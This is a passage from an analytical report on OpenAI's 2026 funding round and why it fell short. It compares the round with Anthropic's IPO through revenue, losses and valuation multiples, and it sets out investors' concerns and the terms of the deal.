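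### Trust in the accounts

OpenAI was already losing money and needed a lot of cash when investors gave it $122 billion in March, so those problems can't fully explain why the November round was hard to close. By October, those investors had also seen a slow quarter, a delayed IPO and a public correction to the revenue figure they watched most closely. The slow quarter was already becoming less of a concern. The documents that lowered annualized revenue to $50 billion also reported 77% growth in three months, so an investor who read them closely would have seen that the business was speeding up.

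Good quarterly results are less likely to reassure investors who distrust a company's figures. As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders mostly saw annualized revenue and adjusted losses, which both leave a lot out. Annualized revenue can mislead when a company's sales and prices are changing quickly. Mills notes that stock-market investors prefer actual revenue and consider annualized figures better suited to young startups. By delaying its IPO, OpenAI also delayed having to publish full accounts.

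The complaints about opaque accounts come from unnamed investors, and the Financial Times published them only after Anthropic's IPO. They are better evidence about the investors OpenAI was still trying to attract in November than about those who cut their commitments in October. One adviser to wealthy individuals told the paper that none of their clients was interested in the round. OpenAI hoped to reach such clients through its retail offering, and they would normally have less access to a company's managers and private documents than a large fund has.

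Professional investors with better access were divided. The venture capital firms that still planned to invest on deadline day had presumably seen the October documents and went ahead anyway. Other investors could soon compare OpenAI's private figures with a full set of published accounts from Anthropic, whose IPO filing of 2 November disclosed its third-quarter revenue and operating loss.

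## The case that Anthropic's listing drew the money away

Investors who hesitated over OpenAI in October knew they could soon buy shares in its closest rival, Anthropic. They expected Anthropic to list in mid-November, about two weeks after OpenAI's deadline. The two companies draw on similar investors, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says*.

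The listing could have hurt OpenAI in two ways. Funds may have set aside money for Anthropic that they would otherwise have invested in OpenAI. Or they may have had enough for both, but thought OpenAI was expensive once they could compare it with Anthropic. The evidence for these two claims is different.

### A race against Anthropic's calendar

On 29 September, the day Bloomberg first reported OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target, Reuters reported figures from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before its IPO. Two weeks later, OpenAI met sovereign wealth funds and other large long-term investors in the same week as Anthropic's investor day, according to a Reuters report of 19 October relayed by 赵 in *报道：OpenAI 计划在Anthropic上市前加快融资步伐*. Reuters' sources said OpenAI was moving much faster than is usual for a deal of this size.

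Anthropic published its IPO filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline. It added third-quarter results on 2 November, four days before OpenAI's first close. Neither version gave a share price.

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed up 17% that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week, Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the IPO price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price Anthropic was worth roughly $2.2 trillion.

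Investors deciding whether to invest in OpenAI on 30 October knew none of this. They had Anthropic's accounts, a rough date for its listing, and press reports of a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

### What each company offered a buyer

Anthropic's biggest attraction was growth. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, to $11.6 billion, far outpacing OpenAI's, as the Wall Street Journal pointed out in the report on the weak round that Коммерсантъ relayed. The third quarter looked different:

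| 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | OpenAI, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 18% | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.2 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Operating result | $1.0 billion profit | not reported | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |

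Anthropic's growth rates come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its adjusted profit for the second quarter is an estimate based on the 19% margin that Nolan reports. Anthropic's adjusted results leave out non-cash donations to charity as well as staff shares.

OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic over the summer, but it did not give investors its third-quarter results until 10 November. Anthropic's slowdown was visible earlier. Its first filing gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple of revenue in a 2024 quarter, from which *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated about $16.9 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had already had to calm major investors about the slowdown at a briefing in October. So Anthropic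 had visible problems of its own, and OpenAI was still growing. But although OpenAI had been almost three times Anthropic's size in 2025, Anthropic was much the larger business by late 2026. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), while OpenAI expected about $35 billion for the whole year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*.

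The difference in losses was even larger. In the third quarter, OpenAI's operating loss was $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's was about 3 cents. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying that OpenAI lost more in that quarter than Anthropic had since its founding. The two totals must be close, because Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 alone was over $8 billion.

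Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months looks much worse, but about $94 billion of it is a non-cash accounting charge on its financing agreements. These are mainly convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it will owe the lenders are worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

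The filing also gave investors reasons for caution. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and some contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Its customers have committed to much less. Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, and much of Anthropic's revenue is not under long-term contract. Anthropic also warned, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates" (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026).

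Anthropic disclosed more about its 2026 finances than OpenAI did, and it was legally accountable for what it disclosed. It published full quarterly statements, customer numbers and long lists of risks, and under American law buyers can sue over material errors in an IPO filing. The public had only a few OpenAI totals for 2026, all from unnamed sources. Investors in the round saw more than that, but some still complained that the finances were opaque. This difference in disclosure mattered more than whether the accounts were audited. Anthropic's 2026 results are unaudited, and OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 had leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron and been verified by the Financial Times. Those accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

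Buyers of Anthropic's shares could also sell them on any trading day. In the first two weeks of trading, a buyer who lost confidence could get out at a small loss, and one who held on until December could take a large profit. OpenAI's new shareholders would probably have to wait for an IPO in 2027, and 赵 reports that investors familiar with the company were already considering what would happen if the IPO slipped again. Investors normally want a lower price for shares they can't easily sell.

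### Why the two revenue figures do not match

Anthropic's revenue is higher than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers gross, while OpenAI counts some of them net. Anthropic argues that its method is correct because it is the "principal" in the sale, meaning the party that sets the price and delivers the service.

Sales through Amazon and Google made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $2.16 billion, according to Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Reuters calculated that the two providers kept about $351 million of that, or 16%. Subtracting their share would have cut Anthropic's total revenue by about 8%.

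Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and staff this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That amount is plausible for 2026, because 8% of nine months' revenue is about $2.5 billion, but it would be far too high for 2025.

Anthropic still leads when both companies' revenue is put on the same basis, but the size of its lead changes. If the 2025 proportions still held, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $15.7 billion on a net basis, 57% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. On a gross basis, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion if it exceeded the net figure by 40%, as the $70 billion and $50 billion annualized figures suggest, and Anthropic would lead by only 21%. These estimates are rough. 董 reports that investors tried the same conversion in October and concluded that they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

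### Did the IPO use up the money?

The size of Anthropic's listing makes it plausible that it drew money away from OpenAI. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, more than four times the $19 billion gap between OpenAI's first target and its first close. Suppose a fund has $1 billion left to invest in AI companies this year and wants $700 million of Anthropic's shares. It has at most $300 million for OpenAI, even if it would like to invest more. In October it would have to hold back the $700 million, because it would not yet know the price of Anthropic's shares or how many it would get.

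Reuters' report of 19 October is the best evidence that OpenAI worried about losing investment to Anthropic's IPO. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to secure money from funds that might otherwise put more into the IPO, and some investors saw OpenAI's hurry as an attempt to claim the capital first. But no report names a fund that cut its commitment to OpenAI in order to buy Anthropic's shares. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was in talks on 19 October, and Milwaukee Sun does not list it among the expected backers eleven days later, but there is no evidence that it moved the money to Anthropic.

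An IPO also reaches many buyers who would never have joined OpenAI's round. Ordinary savers can buy listed shares, and large mutual funds can hold far more of them than of private shares. These funds can sell other shares to buy into an IPO, so much of the $81 billion was probably never available to OpenAI.

Anthropic's listing also competed for investors' and bankers' time. Reuters described investors having to assess two complicated deals within days or weeks of each other, and a fund might well put off the one whose accounts it knew less well. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) relays a later Reuters report that Anthropic kept bankers on its IPO off OpenAI work for six months. That may have made it harder for OpenAI to find experienced bankers, though no report connects the rule to the shortfall.

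### Did Anthropic make OpenAI look expensive?

OpenAI apparently saw this danger too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, citing the same Reuters report, states that OpenAI wanted to avoid direct comparison with Anthropic's disclosures. PitchBook (2026), a private-company research firm, had expected investors to make such a comparison at OpenAI's own IPO, using Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, as the benchmark for pricing OpenAI.

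A simple way to compare the prices is to divide each valuation by third-quarter revenue multiplied by four:

| | Valuation | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first asking price | $1.4 trillion | 35 |
| OpenAI, price paid | $1.25 trillion | 31 |
| Anthropic, as the press expected in October | $2 trillion | 29 |
| Anthropic, IPO price | $1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Anthropic, 4 December | about $2.2 trillion | 32 |

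Relative to revenue, OpenAI's reduced price was only slightly higher than the price investors expected Anthropic to charge in October. On the rough gross estimate, OpenAI's multiple falls to 22, the same as Anthropic's at the IPO. Investors therefore had little reason to call OpenAI overpriced on revenue alone. OpenAI's losses were a better reason, because at equal multiples most buyers would prefer Anthropic, which was close to breaking even.

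According to The News International, the Financial Times also listed Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation among the pressures on OpenAI. This supports the claim that investors compared OpenAI with Anthropic, but only for those who were still deciding after mid-November.

"The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times, according to Landymore. The investor could have meant that Anthropic had taken the available money or that it had made OpenAI look worse, and Landymore gives no further explanation. The Financial Times published the remark on 1 December, so it is weak evidence about why other investors cut their commitments in October.

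### Room for both companies

Some funds back both companies, so investors don't have to choose one or the other. An investor who believes in AI but can't tell which company will win has good reason to own some of each. But funds still have a limit on how much they can invest in AI, and a fund with a large stake in Anthropic may want less of OpenAI.

In August, before OpenAI had begun the autumn round, Sarah Friar told staff that "we are running our own race", referring to the timing of the two IPOs. By October, if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI was setting its timetable around Anthropic's.

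The IPO price is a more serious objection to the idea that investors were simply rushing to Anthropic. The company went public at $1.5 trillion, a quarter below the $2 trillion the press had first expected, so investors were bargaining hard with it too. The $2 trillion was never a formal asking price, so this discount is less exact than OpenAI's. But Anthropic sold all the shares it offered at the lower figure, while OpenAI cut its price by 11% and was still $9 billion short of its reduced target at the first close.

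## The case that the price was too high, and how OpenAI changed the offer

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that OpenAI asked willing buyers to pay too much. Dina relays a Financial Times report, based on documents, that some investors pushed back on the $1.4 trillion valuation. Price was also the only obstacle OpenAI could remove by itself, and it tried to do so on 22 October.

### An offer at $1.2 trillion

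The best evidence that buyers wanted a lower price predates the round. In mid-September, investors proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. The New York Times reported this on 16 September, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI based its figure on growing demand for Codex, its coding tool, and on its latest models.

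The two sides therefore started $300 billion apart, and OpenAI had given up $250 billion of that by the time anyone paid. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI first sought $1.5 trillion, while most outlets reported $1.4 trillion. OpenAI may have opened at the higher figure and put the lower one to investors two weeks later.

It is not clear how much those first investors would have put in at $1.2 trillion. Their offer is good evidence that OpenAI had buyers near that price, but not that they would have invested the full $30 billion. It is also unclear who they were. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*, identifies them as investors from the United Arab Emirates, while 凤凰网, summarising the same CNBC report, mentions only "investors".

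### A fixed price and no lead investor

In ordinary venture capital deals, investors submit terms and a lead investor negotiates the valuation with the company. In early October, OpenAI had no lead investor but was already presenting $1.4 trillion as a fixed price, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026) draws the same contrast.

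A lead investor usually studies the company closely, agrees on a price with it and invests a large sum at that price. Smaller investors can then rely partly on the lead's work. This round had no lead, so each investor had to judge for itself a price that only OpenAI had endorsed. An investor who thought OpenAI was worth $1.2 trillion could say no or wait, but had little room to bargain.

By 22 October, CNBC's sources had named the Emirati investors and Coatue as leaders of the round. Bloomberg reported only that Coatue was in talks to co-lead. News of the lead investors came out on the same day as news of the lower price, so those investors may have bargained the price down, though no outlet reported that they did.

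### The price as a multiple of revenue

Whether $1.4 trillion looked expensive depended partly on which revenue figure an investor used. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion gross and about $50 billion net, and the table divides each valuation by both figures.

| Valuation | Multiple of $70 billion | Multiple of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (OpenAI's view in mid-September) | 21 | 30 |
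| $1.4 trillion (asking price) | 20 | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion (price paid) | 18 | 25 |
| $1.2 trillion (investors' offer in September) | 17 | 24 |
| $1 trillion | 14 | 20 |

The multiples in the last column are lower than those in the earlier comparison with Anthropic because they use OpenAI's revenue at the end of September, when it was well above the average for the quarter.

An investor who was willing to pay 20 times revenue and believed the $70 billion figure would have accepted $1.4 trillion in September, but only $1 trillion after seeing the $50 billion figure. The price cut to $1.25 trillion was much too small for this investor, because it still meant paying 25 times revenue. An investor who had used net revenue all along would have seen the multiple fall from 28 to 25 and thought the offer had improved. It isn't clear from the press accounts which kind of investor had objected to the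 price.

Revenue multiples are a crude guide because they leave out costs, spending commitments and growth. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, which is over 13 years of revenue at September's rate. Growth matters most for a company that is still losing money.

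A rough calculation gives an idea of how much growth the price required. Suppose an investor plans to hold the shares for four years and wants a return of 15% a year. Suppose also that by then OpenAI keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and that the stock market values it at 25 times that profit. At a starting price of $1.25 trillion, the company would have to be worth about $2.19 trillion after four years:

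1.25 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 2.19

That requires a profit of about $87 billion and revenue of about $350 billion, seven times the September rate. The same steps for other starting prices give:

| Starting price | Value needed after four years | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | $2.45 trillion | $392 billion | 67% |
| $1.25 trillion | $2.19 trillion | $350 billion | 63% |
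| $1 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $280 billion | 54% |

The assumptions are illustrative, and every figure would be higher if OpenAI sold more shares in the meantime. The 11% price cut lowered the growth OpenAI needed over four years only from 67% a year to 63%. An investor who doubted the first figure would probably doubt the second, so the cut was unlikely to win over many long-term sceptics.

The cut mattered more to investors who planned to sell soon after the IPO. If OpenAI listed at $1.4 trillion, they would make 12% if they had bought at $1.25 trillion and nothing if they had bought at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was pitching the round as a bridge to its IPO, so it had reason to care about these investors.

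### The case for the price

Investors who liked the deal could point out that OpenAI had become cheaper relative to its revenue. In March they had accepted a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, about 30 times annualized revenue, when the company was taking in $2 billion a month. If that revenue figure was net, as seems likely, even the rejected price of $1.4 trillion was a slightly lower multiple of revenue.

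Growth had also picked up since the spring. In a television interview on 6 November, Sarah Friar said that OpenAI's business had grown 70% from the second quarter to the third and that its enterprise business had doubled, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). Quarterly revenue rose only about 50%, so Friar was probably describing the rise in annualized revenue between the start and end of the quarter. Deutscher reports that Greg Brockman dated the recovery to the release of the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic's growth was slowing at the same time.

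OpenAI's price also looked modest next to the valuation Anthropic was seeking. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and in October it was reportedly seeking between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to 凤凰网. Its valuation would then have risen 55% to 107% in about six months. OpenAI was asking for a 47% increase since March.

But investors were becoming less willing to pay such prices for Anthropic too. By early November several of its own investors thought even $1.5 trillion was unrealistic, and one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deutscher. Anthropic also had a better claim to a high valuation because of its growth over the year and its much smaller losses. The comparison with March is therefore the better argument for OpenAI's price, although multiples normally fall as a company gets larger,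 and the March investors may have overpaid.

### Cheaper shares, then fewer of them

OpenAI kept its asking price for about three weeks. On 19 October, Reuters' sources still described a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). Three days later OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, presumably to satisfy the investors who had objected.

The price cut seemed to work at first, but by the deadline commitments were far below what CNBC's sources had expected at the new price. That shortfall is hard to explain if price was the main problem, because $1.25 trillion was only 4% above what investors had offered in September. CNBC's sources may have been too optimistic, or the price investors would accept may have fallen again, since AI shares dropped sharply in the days between the cut and the deadline.

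OpenAI next lowered the target to about $20 billion and left the price unchanged. The smaller target brought in no money, but it made $11 billion look better, at 55% of the goal instead of 37%. OpenAI may also have simply been admitting how much demand there was.

OpenAI had reasons to sell fewer shares rather than lower the price again. A second price cut within two weeks would have looked like distress and given future IPO buyers a lower price to bargain from. OpenAI also still had most of the March money. In September, one of Bloomberg's sources said that new money could let the company delay its IPO by a quarter or two and support more acquisitions. Those options were useful but not urgent. None of OpenAI's executives has publicly explained the choice.

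The 30 October deadline was meant to get investors to sign before Anthropic listed. It produced a first group of investors, but it also showed publicly that demand was weak. On deadline day the Financial Times reported that the first close would probably raise less than $20 billion, because some investors had reduced their allocations. Dina and Milwaukee Sun both summarise that report, but neither names these investors or says how much they reduced their allocations.

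Closing in parts let OpenAI take the available money while it sought more. On 6 November, the day the money arrived, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that the company planned to raise up to $20 billion in two parts and still expected to finish within weeks.

OpenAI turned to wealthy individuals to help fill the second part. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) describes the later offer to individuals as a way to bring the total closer to $20 billion. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was working with investment banks to reach wealthy people and retail investors in general, according to DoNews' *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026).

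Raising $9 billion this way would take 9,000 buyers at $1 million each. They would buy at the same $1.25 trillion valuation as the large funds, despite buying later and after several weeks of bad publicity about the round. Banks can bring in people who would never otherwise be offered OpenAI shares, and some would pay for the chance to own part of a famous company before it lists. But a retail offering at the same price gives people who think the price is too high no more reason to buy.

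### The Emirati money and the computing deal

The largest backers were investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi. On 5 October, Bloomberg reported that a group of Emirati funds might together invest up to $10 billion. By 6 November the group had committed billions of dollars, according to 钛媒体.

MGX was an obvious candidate. It had raised close to $50 billion this year and already owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanciuc. Those stakes meant it didn't have to bet on only one AI company. It also ran a $30 billion infrastructure fund with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia.

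OpenAI would also get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, which it could use if it needed the capacity but would not have to. The Financial Times described this as part of the investment deal. CNBC, citing one source, reported that OpenAI was negotiating a separate commercial agreement alongside the investment. The two outlets may be describing the same arrangement. Neither the price of the capacity nor its size has been disclosed.

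The computing deal looks like an inducement for both sides, since OpenAI needs computing capacity and the Emirati investors would gain a likely customer for new data centres. None of the outlets that reported the deal treated it as an obstacle to the round. But it makes the $1.25 trillion price harder to interpret, because an investor who also expects to earn rent from OpenAI can afford to pay more for its shares than a pension fund can. The largest backers may therefore have accepted a price that purely financial investors thought was too high.

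### Who invested

Press accounts agree on most of the names but not on who paid at the first close:

| Investor | First close | Wider round |
|---|---|---|
| Coatue | Yes, according to Bloomberg | Named as a leader of the round by CNBC |
| T. Rowe Price, an American asset manager | Yes, according to Bloomberg | Not among the backers the Financial Times listed on 30 October |
| MGX and other Emirati investors | MGX took part, according to Reuters | Largest backers, according to the Financial Times |
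| SoftBank | Yes, according to Reuters | Listed by Bloomberg among the round's other investors |
| Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz | Not reported | Listed by Bloomberg and the Financial Times |
| BlackRock, University of California, Thrive Capital | Not reported | In talks in early October, according to Bloomberg |

According to DoNews, Bloomberg's sources named Coatue and T. Rowe Price as investors in the first close and SoftBank as an investor in the round as a whole. Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX "participated in the funding" (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). "The funding" could mean the $11 billion or the whole round, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

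钛媒体 reported that SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing an investment of several hundred million dollars. If both sums were below $1 billion, at least $9 billion of the first close came from other investors, and the Emirati group is the most likely source of much of it. Coatue would also have led the round while providing less than a tenth of the money, contributing mainly its name and its acceptance of the price.

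A few hundred million dollars is a small sum for SoftBank in particular. EconoTimes reports that on 1 October it finished paying for a separate $30 billion investment in OpenAI, borrowing the last $10 billion. By then it had invested $64.6 billion in total and owned about 13% of the company. SoftBank may have felt its stake was already large enough. Its participation is also weaker evidence that the price was fair than a new investor's would be, because a high valuation raises the value of the shares it already holds. At $1.25 trillion, a 13% stake is worth about $160 billion.

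The last row of the table does not show who pulled back. BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and Thrive were in talks when the price was $1.4 trillion and are missing from the November lists, but those lists are incomplete, and an investor still in talks has no commitment to cut.

### What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI mostly declined to discuss the round. It did not comment on Bloomberg's 5 October report about the Emirati funds or on Reuters' report about SoftBank and MGX two weeks later. It also did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lower target, though Reuters had asked outside business hours.

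The main exception was Friar's interview on 6 November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) says was with CNBC. Friar confirmed the $1.25 trillion pre-money valuation, described it as almost 50% higher than in March, and said the round was still open. The price is therefore much better supported than most facts about the round, because it no longer depends on unnamed sources.

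Friar also denied that OpenAI had cut its price. According to Ehsan, she said the higher figure came from a media report, never from the company. If she meant $1.4 trillion, this contradicts Bloomberg's sources, who said OpenAI had presented that figure to investors as a fixed price. She may instead have meant $1.5 trillion, which Ehsan mentions just before her denial. The press account is more likely to be right, because several newsrooms reported the $1.4 trillion figure and a company selling shares has an interest in denying a price cut.

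In early December Friar told an audience in San Francisco that investors' two main concerns were trust and how OpenAI would make money from its products, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). Price was not one of the two, but a finance chief who is still selling shares is unlikely to say they cost too much. Doubts about future revenue are also closely related to doubts about price, because an investor who expects less revenue will think the same shares are worth less.

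### Terms that remain unpublished

Ehsan notes that the terms of the first close were not disclosed. Outsiders therefore don't know what class of shares the investors received, whether they would be paid before other shareholders if OpenAI were sold or failed, or how soon after an IPO they could sell.

They also don't know whether investors have any protection against a lower IPO price. Companies sometimes promise late investors extra shares if the IPO price falls below what they paid. Suppose OpenAI listed at a valuation of $1 trillion. Without protection, the shares that investors in the first close bought for $11 billion would be worth about $8.8 billion. With full protection, OpenAI would give them a quarter more shares, which would bring the value back to $11 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

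There is no evidence that OpenAI made this promise. But an investor who had it could reasonably accept a price of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI while believing the company was worth less. The price alone therefore doesn't show how much the investors in the first close thought OpenAI was worth.

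## Which explanation fits what happened next

OpenAI had $11 billion in hand on 6 November and expected up to $9 billion more within weeks. At the start of December it was still looking for the rest. The four explanations imply different things about those weeks, so later events help to test them. But nothing that happened in November can have caused a shortfall already visible on 30 October.

### A month of trying to fill the round

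On 12 November CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. Four days later Sam Altman and Sarah Friar spoke at a Semafor event, which Dina (2026) covers in *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*. Friar described the round as unplanned and opportunistic, and said OpenAI was now closing it. In this account, a well-known publication wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money, and investors then contacted the company. Altman said that investors were bullish and that the scepticism came from journalists.

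Friar's account agrees with CNBC's earlier report that investors made the first approach, but it fits less well with what followed. By 30 September, Bloomberg had reported a financing push, according to *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026), and OpenAI later set investors a deadline. Calling the round unplanned also makes the shortfall sound smaller, because it implies that OpenAI had no target to miss. If investors did approach OpenAI unprompted in September, something cooled their interest within about six weeks.

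The Financial Times, which according to Faisal spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising, reported on 1 December that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The adviser whose wealthy clients had no interest in the round also described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Those investors have their own reasons to help, since a failed round would lower the value of the shares they already own. If many of them bought under pressure, the $11 billion overstates how much investors wanted the offer on its merits.

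OpenAI answered the Financial Times with figures on growth. It said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and had told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that growth had nearly stopped. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. That puts the outlook at about $62 billion. Several of the Journal's sources gave the $50 billion figure, but only one gave the 20% gap, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

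### Was it $11 billion or $15 billion?

The Financial Times still put the amount secured at $11 billion in December, almost three weeks after CNBC reported $15 billion. 24/7 Wall St. cites the CNBC figure from a one-line post on X, which does not specify whether investors had paid the money or only promised it.

The two figures may measure different things. Faisal describes the $11 billion as secured "in a first close", so the Financial Times may have counted only the money paid by 6 November, while CNBC added about $4 billion of later commitments. But a company trying to show that its round was going well would normally mention another $4 billion, and the published accounts of OpenAI's reply don't include that money. Some of those commitments may have fallen through, or CNBC's source may have been wrong.

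The available reports don't establish which explanation fits. OpenAI had received at least $11 billion and was between $5 billion and $9 billion short of its reduced target. The round was incomplete on either figure, but the estimate of how much demand returned in November depends on which is correct.

### Events that came too late

The Democrats swept the American midterm elections on 3 November, and Landymore lists fear of a regulatory crackdown among the reasons AI shares were weak afterwards. The French article *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars supplémentaires* also mentions the results as a source of uncertainty around the first close. But OpenAI's deadline had passed four days before the vote, and the $11 billion committed by then was still committed on 6 November, so the result doesn't seem to have made any large investor withdraw.

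A fund that expected the elections to bring a Democratic victory and stricter AI rules had a reason to hold back in October, but there is little evidence that any did. Dina's account of the Financial Times report from 30 October mentions falling AI shares but not politics. The elections could more easily have affected the wealthy individuals OpenAI hoped to reach later. But the Nasdaq 100 was slightly higher on 12 November than on deadline day, so there was no immediate panic in technology shares.

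In late October the press still expected Anthropic to list at up to $2 trillion, which made OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation look modest. Investors learned only on about 19 November that Anthropic would list at $1.5 trillion, so the low IPO price hurt OpenAI more in late November than it could have in October. Some investors may have guessed in October that Anthropic would have to accept less, but no report shows that this guess led anyone to cut a commitment to OpenAI.

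**The flat revenue.** The Journal's report came out on 3 December, but the slowdown it described began in October. Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. The Journal's sources mainly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. An investor with very recent sales figures might have noticed a slow October before signing, and investors approached in late November had much more evidence of the slowdown.

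Even with the slowdown, OpenAI's 2026 revenue was roughly in line with the $35 billion it had forecast to investors. Revenue for the first three quarters was about $22.4 billion, and a fourth quarter at an annual rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. But the flat months made the 2027 forecast harder to reach. If revenue stayed at its November level through December, it would have to grow by about 11% every month of 2027 to reach $105 billion for the year.

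### What each explanation would lead one to expect

The explanations overlap, but they differ on four points. The table separates the two ways in which Anthropic could have hurt the round.

| Main reason for the shortfall | First price cut | Demand at $1.25 trillion | Demand after Anthropic listed | Other AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors had turned against AI | After the sell-off | Weak until markets recover | Follows the market | Also struggle |
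| OpenAI's finances | After the revenue correction of 8 October | Weak | Still weak | Raise money |
| Anthropic took the money | At any time | Weak until the listing | Recovers | Anthropic succeeds, others struggle |
| Anthropic made OpenAI look expensive | At any time | Weak | Still weak | Raise money |
| The asking price | Once investors object | Strong | Little change | Raise money |
| **What happened** | 22 October, before the market's two worst days | $11 billion by the deadline | Round unfilled on 1 December | Anthropic raised $119.5 billion |

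#### The price fell before the worst of the sell-off

Investors had offered a $1.2 trillion valuation in mid-September, almost three weeks before the Nasdaq Composite peaked, so some buyers thought OpenAI was asking too much while the market was still rising. The sell-off can't have caused that disagreement, but it may have strengthened the buyers' position, because AI shares had been falling for two weeks when OpenAI cut its price. The correction to OpenAI's revenue figure came in the same two weeks, so the date of the price cut doesn't show whether the sell-off or the correction mattered more.

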